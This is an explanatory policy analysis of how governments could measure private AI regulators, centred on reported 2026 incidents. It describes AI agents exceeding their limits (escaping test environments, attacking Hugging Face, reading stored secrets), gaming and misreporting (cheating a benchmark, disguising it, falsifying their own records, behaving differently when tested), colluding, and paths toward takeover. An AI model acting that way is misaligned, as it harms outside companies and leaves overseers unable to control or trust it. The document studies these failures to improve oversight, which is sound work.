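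Without rotation, researchers can try to predict ratings and treat the difference between the actual and predicted ratings as the examiner's own contribution. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision as Information Production*, correctly predicted 70% to 80% of bank ratings from public data. Some examiners were consistently stricter than predicted, and lenient ratings tended to precede more bad loans. But the difference also reflects what examiners learned in private, since ratings were closer to the prediction when the examiner worked off-site or was based far away, so it is hard to tell a harsh examiner from a well-informed one with this method.

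### Too few developers

These studies compared hundreds or thousands of firms, but only a handful of developers build the most advanced AI models. Suppose six developers are split equally between two regulators, which can happen in 20 ways. A randomization test calculates the share of possible assignments that would produce a difference at least as large as the real one, as *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) explains. Even if all three of one regulator's developers improved more than all three of the other's, that share would be 2 in 20, or 10%, counting differences in either direction, so no result could reach the usual 5% standard, however good the regulator was. With eight developers split equally, the minimum would be 2 in 70, or about 3%.

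Ordinary statistical tests can appear to do better, but only because they understate the uncertainty. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated a standard test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time. It gave one 84% of the time with one treated unit and 15% of the time with five. Each simulation included 100 untreated units, so adding dozens of small AI companies to the comparison would not solve the problem.

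Tests that avoid these false alarms often miss real effects. Suppose one regulator removes 1 more precursor per million tasks than the other, and the changes at different developers have a standard deviation of 1. With three developers each, an ordinary two-group test would detect the difference only about 16% of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would require 17 developers per regulator, or 34 in all.

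Counting more precursors at each developer would not help much either. A million recorded events can give a very precise rate for one developer, but they all occur under the same managers, models and safety budget.

### Rotating regulators and splitting up products

A government could learn more from six developers by having each work with both regulators in turn and tossing a coin to decide each developer's order. That raises the number of possible assignments from 20 to 64 and lowers the smallest possible p-value from 10% to about 3%. Each developer is also compared with itself, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the comparison. Repeating the coin tosses for a second pair of periods would give 4,096 possible assignments.

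Rotation also has drawbacks. If the first regulator persuades a developer to improve its testing, the improvement carries over into the second regulator's term. A government could ignore results from the first few months after each change, but by then the second regulator might be judging a different model. A new regulator also has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this takes a lot of work, as it does in financial auditing. Agarwal and colleagues found another drawback in banking, where alternating examiners were more lenient overall than the earlier arrangement, in which the tougher examiner was always present.

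Another option is to assign regulators randomly by product, so that one might oversee a developer's coding agent and another its chatbot. Six developers with four products each would provide 24 units instead of six, and comparing products within a company would remove the effects of its budget and culture. This could work for faults specific to one product, such as a coding agent that deletes files without permission, but it would work badly for biological weapons because several products may run on the same model. If one regulator got the developer to remove dangerous knowledge from that model, the other regulator's products would also become safer, and the measured difference between the regulators would shrink.

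### Faults that the regulator found first

Some measures avoid much of the attribution problem because they record only the regulator's work. One is the accuracy of its readings, which repeat visits checked in Gujarat. Another is the number of serious faults it found before the developer or anyone else did. The OECD's task group on nuclear regulators proposed something similar but did not really try it.

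The government could require a developer to deposit a sealed list of known faults before each review, so that it couldn't later claim to have already known about a fault the regulator found. The regulator would get credit only for faults missing from the list. The government would also need to grade the faults by severity, or the regulator could fill its report with trivial ones.

The regulator's contribution depends on whether it misses the same things as the developer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* treats this as a correlation between their misses, which could be high if both use the same AI model to look for faults. Suppose that a model has 100 faults and that the developer and the regulator each miss 20 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the regulator will find about 16 of the 20 that the developer missed. If the correlation is 0.5, it will find only about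 8:

faults only the regulator finds = 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − correlation)

Its overall detection rate is 80% in both cases, but in the second it adds half as much.

A raw count of the faults that a regulator finds first still favours regulators of careless developers, who leave more to find. Dividing that count by all the faults the developer missed would be fairer, but nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. Planted violations can give a known total, provided that the developer's staff also search for them without being told they were planted.

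Counting faults also leaves out deterrence. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because they expected honest reports, which left fewer violations to find. An AI regulator might likewise be the first to find very few faults if developers feared its reviews enough to fix their models beforehand.

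## The AI incidents of 2026 and what reporting laws counted

A count of faults depends on how hard people look for them, and in 2026 several AI developers discovered faults they had missed. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by acting on computers with little supervision. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack injured nobody, which made it the kind of precursor that a government might use to judge a private regulator, but California's incident-reporting law did not cover it.

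### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but some found ways to message each other and reach the internet. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

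METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

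The dates below come from OpenAI, Axios and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
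| July 5–8 | The security team responds to an outage that the agents caused and makes repairs; testing resumes |
| July 11–13 | The agents' attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' intrusion into its own systems |
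| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and stopped it. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to work out that its own agents were responsible, and it found this out through an alert about a different intrusion.

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs eight weeks earlier, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. Warnings had also failed to reach the right people at Davis-Besse.

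OpenAI also had the data for a leading indicator. When it later reviewed its training records, it found that unauthorized communication between agents, attempts to find hidden files and attempts to probe system settings had all increased during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. Training had sometimes rewarded such behavior. The trend might have been less clear at the time, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve the software that searched the records.

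The company already had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### An outside investigation on the developer's terms

OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at the company instead of the two originally planned. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

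OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and they had seven questions to answer. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

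METR acknowledges that its researchers knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. The IAEA's reviewers also depend on invitations, and they too seem to soften their wording more than their findings.

Even on these terms, the outsiders corrected the public account. OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out, within hours of making contact, how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. An official grading the incident would probably take an attempt to disguise cheating more seriously than an attempt to look up answers.

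The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A private regulator investigating a similar incident would face the same volume of evidence.

### What other developers found when they searched

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had hacked three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026). Meta made a similar admission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes how a Claude agent had also manipulated people during testing that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted.

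These incidents had different causes, though they look alike in a list. In Anthropic's three cases, a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had told them they were in a closed simulation, so they treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. Many of OpenAI's agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task but joined it anyway. But the Japanese news site TechFeed reports that one of Anthropic's models also carried on after concluding that it had probably reached a real system.

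Anthropic disclosed more incidents on October 9. It had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform tasks on random web pages, and on July 18 the model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The police said the tip had gone into spam and no investigator had received it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Another model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August, after a practice version failed to load. The department processed none of them.

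*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic did not find the false tip until late September and told the police in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The company's July search would have missed the tip because it covered cybersecurity tests, and the tip came from another kind of test. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

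Members of Congress have asked whether anyone could have noticed sooner. Rep. Casar's office sent Anthropic a follow-up letter asking whether its staff, or those of its testing contractor Irregular, had seen unexpected network traffic before July 23. According to the letter, Anthropic had not answered the same question in August.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

Agents were exceeding their instructions well before July. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR collected them for a risk assessment it carried out in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

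METR scores each incident on two scales:

- **Overreach** is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, for example by getting out of a test environment or using resources it had no permission to use.
- **Deception** is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the task's bounds, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down. An AI model ranks the incidents within each tier. Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

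Separate scales are more informative than one total. An agent that openly breaks a rule and an agent that conceals a minor violation could have the same total, although they call for different remedies. The scores measure severity. Unlike the NRC's, they are not probabilities of catastrophe, so they can't be added up to estimate risk.

The catalogue is also unsuitable for ranking developers. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 came from reports that Anthropic published about its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. None came from Google or Meta. A government that counted these incidents would rate Anthropic worst, largely because it published the most.

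The record of the other 20 cases is also incomplete. Eighteen came from METR's evaluations. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in these evaluations and listed only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

No agent in the catalogue had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its records, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 "if applied". But OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to the tests involved in the July attack. By then, agents had also learned to falsify parts of the records of their own actions. METR found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

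### What the law counted

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out its four categories:

1. Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or injury.
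2. Harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has materialized.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
4. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version set thresholds of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

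The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm can be indirect, but it must have occurred.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA took a different approach in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026. The document calls advanced AI "super intelligence". It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator had set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

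| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Precursors included | Time limit for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident (California, New York) | In three of the four categories | Some deception of the developer | In California, 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Serious incident (EU) | Yes | None | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Control incident or near-miss (US federal guidance) | No | Agents exceeding their limits, or nearly doing so | None, since reporting is voluntary |

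Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the July attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Since the attack killed and injured nobody and was not a catastrophe, only the fourth category could have applied. It arguably did, because the agents tried to falsify their own records. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as deceiving the developer, and somebody would also have to show that their behavior materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer decides first whether an event meets that standard, and has a strong incentive to conclude that it doesn't.

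State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. The law fell short of that aim when it missed one of the most informative events of its first year.

EU reporting rules have a further gap. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay, but only once a model is on the market. OpenAI says that an unreleased internal research model carried out most of the July attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that the duty may therefore not have applied. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, played a smaller part, so it isn't entirely clear whether the duty applied.

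Even under a broad definition, somebody has to decide what counts as one incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The July attack could count as one incident, as 41 (one for each compromised server) or as 700 (one for each misbehaving agent), and the visa applications could count as one or 20. The FAA had the same difficulty with the disabled airliner in Charlotte.

### New reporting schemes

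In a proposal published on July 28, METR called for developers to log such incidents routinely and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. An investigation should establish what drove the agent's behavior, which parts of its training produced that, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

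Its own investigation of OpenAI fell well short of that standard. The scope excluded OpenAI's planned fixes, and the researchers could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for reporting to the federal government.

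The ten voluntary federal practices on control incidents followed within days, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They recommend that developers test and secure their monitors, preserve evidence, strengthen containment before restarting an agent, and notify the government. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the practices the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on AI test environments. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November 2 bulletin, lists further work on collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents.

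Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August. Developers may therefore be less candid under the new schemes, a problem that aviation's confidential reporting system is meant to prevent. Voluntary schemes may be especially vulnerable because developers can choose not to report at all.

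California proposed going further on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. Gillian Hadfield, who proposed regulatory markets with Clark, was one of four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. Testing during development matters because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic all happened inside the companies' own tests. Legislators would still have to turn the mandatory parts into law.

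In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

### What a private regulator's record would have looked like

No private regulator was overseeing OpenAI in 2026. If one had been, a government reviewing its licence on July 10, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face, would have reached different conclusions depending on the measure it used:

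| Measure | What these events would have shown by July 10 |
|---|---|
| Incidents reportable under SB 53 | None |
| Control incidents under the later federal definition | At least one, in late May, if OpenAI had reported it |
| Share of AI activity that OpenAI monitored | Probably high, with no coverage of the tests that led to the attack |
| Time taken to find the cause of a warning | More than six weeks, with the cause still unknown |

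The monitoring figure would have been misleading in much the same way as Davis-Besse's green ratings. OpenAI was not monitoring tests that asked highly capable models with reduced safeguards to hack software. An average would still have looked reassuring, because the company was monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. A government would need to ask for a separate figure for the riskiest activities.

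The slow response to warnings is the most damaging of the four. It is also the fairest to hold against a regulator, if the regulator knew about them. A regulator that only reviewed models before release might never have seen a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. In that case the government should blame the terms of the licence.

Incident counts would have become harder to interpret after July. If Anthropic's private regulator had done its job by ordering the search that found three hacked companies, the search would have worsened its record, while a regulator that ordered no search would have kept a clean one.

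The number of incidents a developer finds depends heavily on how many test runs it checks. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six had reached real companies, or about one in 23,500. A developer with the same underlying rate that checked 5,000 runs at random would have had about an 81% chance of finding none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have needed to check about 70,000, even if its search never overlooked one. This calculation treats runs as independent, which overstates the chance of finding one, because the six runs belonged to only three incidents.

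A government should therefore ask how many runs a developer searched, how it chose them and what kinds of testing it left out. The government could measure how well the developer searches by planting records of fake incidents and counting how many the developer finds.

The count also depends on the amount of testing. If a regulator required twice as many tests, it could expect roughly twice as many incidents at the same level of safety, so the government would need to look at incidents per test rather than the total. That rate would still depend on the kind of test, because an agent has more opportunity to attack real systems in a hacking exercise than in a writing exercise.

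OpenAI's reforms suggest a measure that depends less on searching. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A private regulator could report how often staff meet that deadline, and a government could check a random sample of the alerts staff dismissed. The sample would have to include alerts the developer had graded as less severe, since downgrading an alert would be the easiest way to avoid the deadline.

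## How well AI precursor measures would predict severe harm

A government could compute several measures of a private regulator's work from records like those OpenAI and Anthropic produced in 2026. AI has caused too little severe harm to show how well any of these measures predicts it, but they may still be good enough to tell a better regulator from a worse one.

### Five measures and how to compute them

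| Measure | Calculation | An easy way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted incident rate | Add up each incident's estimated chance of ending in severe harm, then divide by the number of agent runs | Look for fewer incidents |
| Share found first | Incidents the regulator found before any outsider did, divided by all incidents that anyone found | Report many trivial incidents |
| Time to detection | Median days from an agent's first unauthorized action to the day the regulator learned of it | Date the start of the incident late |
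| Recurrence after a fix | Of the findings closed at least six months ago, the share whose cause reappeared within six months | Describe the repeat as a new problem |
| Time to close a finding | Median days from the finding to a retest that the system passes | Choose an easy retest |

All five depend on a rule for what counts as one incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight reporting criteria on ten cases. One criterion groups incidents that share a root cause within a set period, so the July attack on Hugging Face would probably count as one incident. Another is meant to catch near-misses but can fail to. Under the criteria, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin would not have triggered an international response, although Gomez and colleagues label it a near-miss.

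Time to detection can be measured only for incidents that have been found. A figure for Anthropic published in June 2026 would have left out its models' hacks of the three companies, which nobody had yet discovered, and would have made detection look faster than it was. A government should therefore keep revising each year's figure as old incidents come to light.

Leaving out unfinished work causes a similar problem. If a regulator closes ten easy findings in 20 days each and leaves ten hard ones open for 200 days, the median for closed findings is 20 days. Including the open findings at their current age raises the median to 110 days.

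Even honestly reported figures for closing findings may be poor predictors of catastrophe. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compared AI companies with the organizations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. They concluded that an organization can complete all its safety processes and still have a disaster.

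### What medicine requires of a substitute

Medical researchers often face the same choice between a quick measure and a slow outcome. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a drug trial uses in place of an outcome that would take too long to observe, such as death. The surrogate is valid only if treatments that improve it also improve the outcome, and a correlation between the two is not enough to show this.

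A treatment can improve a surrogate measure and still make the outcome worse, as happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, gave about 1,500 such patients either a placebo or one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide. It included only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, probably because they could set off fatal heart rhythms themselves.

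The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a formal condition for a valid surrogate in 1989:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

For AI, this means that once a government knows a developer's incident rate, it should not be able to predict catastrophe any better by also knowing which regulator oversees the developer. That could easily be false. Suppose one regulator makes developers remove the causes of incidents, and another lets them train their agents not to do whatever the monitors flag. Both regulators might halve the recorded incident rate, but the agents under the second may only have learned to avoid detection.

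Medical researchers can test a surrogate measure by checking across many trials whether treatments with a larger effect on it also save more lives. No such record exists for AI, so researchers have to simulate the outcome. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests whether a behavior score for 13 models is correlated with their failures in contained scenarios, such as pursuing a hidden goal or cooperating with other AI systems to get around restrictions. Each type of risk has five scenarios and therefore 65 data points, but these are not independent because they come from only 13 models.

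A strong correlation in such a study would be encouraging, but it would not show that improving the score reduces harm. Extra heartbeats were correlated with death too, yet some drugs that suppressed them increased deaths. A more convincing test would start with one model, let a regulator improve its score, and then check whether the improved version failed less often in scenarios that neither the regulator nor the developer had seen. A government could run that trial now, though it would not show whether the simulated failures resemble real ones.

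### Weighting one hypothetical incident

The severity-weighted rate requires an estimate of the probability that each incident would have led to severe harm, as in the NRC's analysis of nuclear precursors. Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment and steals passwords for the developer's internal systems before staff stop it. Four more barriers would have had to fail for severe harm to occur. The figures below are invented, and each is the chance that a barrier would have failed if all the earlier ones had.

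| What would still have had to happen | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passwords open the developer's main computing cluster | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The agent runs copies of itself there for a month unnoticed | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| The copies attack something critical, such as a power grid | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| The attack succeeds and causes severe harm | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **All four** | **1 in 500,000** | **about 1 in 56,000** | **1 in 5,000** |

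Two of the probabilities are each uncertain by a factor of ten, so the result is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sorts likelihoods into bands, each ten times as wide as the last, and this incident could fall into any of three bands.

If the two uncertainties are unrelated, the full range is somewhat too wide, because both figures are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The middle 90% of results then spans a factor of about 23, assuming each figure is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. But both barriers depend on how capable and determined the agent is, so someone who underestimates one will probably underestimate the other. If the two figures are perfectly correlated, the middle 90% spans a factor of about 63.

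*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is exact only when each probability assumes that the earlier barriers have failed. Suppose half of all agents are good at hiding and get past any monitor 50% of the time, while the other half do so 1% of the time. The average agent gets past a monitor 25.5% of the time, and squaring that gives a 6.5% chance of getting past two. The true chance is 12.5%, because an agent that has evaded one monitor is probably a good hider.

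The table also covers only one route to disaster. A full analysis would add the others, such as selling the passwords to criminals, and weight each outcome by its severity. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests graded scales for this, with bands such as 0–10 and 11–100 deaths. If analysts also disagreed tenfold about the number of deaths, this incident's weight would be uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

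### Published models of AI risk

Researchers have begun to build more careful models of this kind. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) presents one based on the July attack, in which an agent has to cheat, escape, gain usable access, keep it and avoid detection before an outside company is harmed. In 100,000 simulated runs for each set of controls, the company was harmed in 2.5% of runs with weak controls, 1.9% with strong network isolation alone, 1.1% with strong monitoring alone and 0.3% when all the controls were strong.

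Ozer and colleagues state that these percentages rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. They put more trust in the ranking, because strong controls came out best and weak controls worst in all 300 repetitions with altered coefficients. This result gives the ranking only limited support. Each coefficient changed by at most 25%, so none could change sign, and a model in which every control reduces risk will nearly always rank using all the controls above using none. Testing whether the order of isolation and monitoring stayed the same would have been harder to pass.

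Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack by people using AI. They estimated the number of attackers, how often each would try, how likely each attack was to succeed and how much damage it would do. In their model, the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine cases.

Nine security experts supplied estimates for one of these models, an attack on small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An AI model playing several experts supplied estimates for all nine models. The humans' and the AI's probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimate of how much AI raised the total risk could be more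 than ten times the AI's. The humans' estimates also became more uncertain when the attackers' AI was assumed to be more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Ransomware attacks are common enough that a model's predictions can be checked against the actual damage. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), notes that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, reviewers will know that something is wrong with it. Catastrophes are too rare for their models to be checked this way.

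Better data would help with some of the earlier steps. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) calculates the chance of an escape by multiplying the chance that an agent attempts something forbidden by the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. A developer can reduce escapes by lowering either one, but a government can't tell from stronger containment whether the agent would still try to escape. Bouke examined 102 published safety evaluations of agents and found that none reported everything needed to estimate how this risk builds up over repeated attempts.

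### How close did the July attack come?

Ajeya Cotra of METR was one of the three outside investigators of the attack. In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the earlier cases, single agents edited a test or looked up an answer, whereas the agents in July cooperated to cheat and to hide it.

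Cotra expects leading agents to be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within about six months of her late-August post. She thinks they could then disable the monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually take over the company's work. By then, governments and armies might depend on those models.

Her figure measures how far an incident progressed toward severe harm, so it can't serve as the probability in a severity weighting. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps and an incident completes five, which puts it halfway. The chance of takeover is then 1 in 100,000 if each remaining step has a 10% chance of succeeding, but 59% if each has a 90% chance.

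Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see the attack mainly as a security failure that known methods of control would have prevented. They think the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. In their view, society sees such behavior while it is still fairly harmless and there is time to react. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

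In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes the escapes and hacks in Cotra's sequence seriously but thinks they are unlikely to be precursors of its final step, AI overthrowing governments by military force. He considers such a takeover much harder than others suggest. He would rather policymakers focus on poorly controlled AI in armed forces, which could cause large-scale harm without a takeover.

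These writers broadly agree about what happened in July but disagree about the barriers that remained. Kapoor and Narayanan think ordinary security could have stopped the agents early, and Steckler thinks armies would be very hard to overcome later. Counting incidents can't settle the question about armies, since no incident has got that far. Experiments could narrow the disagreement about the earlier barriers, for instance by measuring how long a test agent can run inside a company's systems before staff notice. Until then, a government's weighted totals of its regulators' incidents would depend heavily on which of these experts set the weights.

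### Capabilities that grow within the measuring year

Any weight that depends on an agent's abilities goes out of date quickly. METR measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6)).

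The growth rate of AI time horizons seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% change in either direction would put yearly growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The time horizon of any one model is much less certain. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

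Suppose incidents per million runs halve over a year, while the chance that each incident would end in severe harm rises tenfold. The risk per run has then risen fivefold, but a government still weighting incidents by January's estimate of that chance would report that the risk had halved. Time horizon is not a direct measure of danger, so the real change in that chance could be smaller or larger than tenfold. A government could have experts reassess the weights every quarter, and compare regulators only within the same quarter so that all of them face models of similar ability.

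### One model behind many deployments

Thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, so a flaw in it can affect all of them at once. Suppose that 1,000 deployments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious escape in a year. If the escapes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Bouke shows that without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

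At the low end of that range, all 1,000 deployments fail together or none do. The expected number of escapes is still one a year, but it now comes as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a thousand simultaneous escapes. A quiet year is then very weak evidence of safety. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective number of deployments = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two deployments. If ρ is 0.01, a government learns about as much from 1,000 deployments as it would from 91 independent ones.

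Nuclear analysts deal with a milder version of this problem. In the risk models in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022), between 2% and 20% of failures in a safety system have a cause that also disables its backups. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time and failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, both fail about 1 time in 900. AI safeguards could be more prone to shared failures, since a developer may use the same model as both the agent and its monitor. Unlike pumps, the agents in July also told each other what they had learned.

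### Agents that behave differently in tests

An incident rate from tests is useful only if agents behave the same way outside the tests. If a model recognizes half of its tests and behaves well in those, the measured rate of misbehavior will be half the true rate. More capable models may recognize more tests, so the measured rate could fall as the danger grows. Some heart drugs similarly improved patients' readings while increasing their risk of death.

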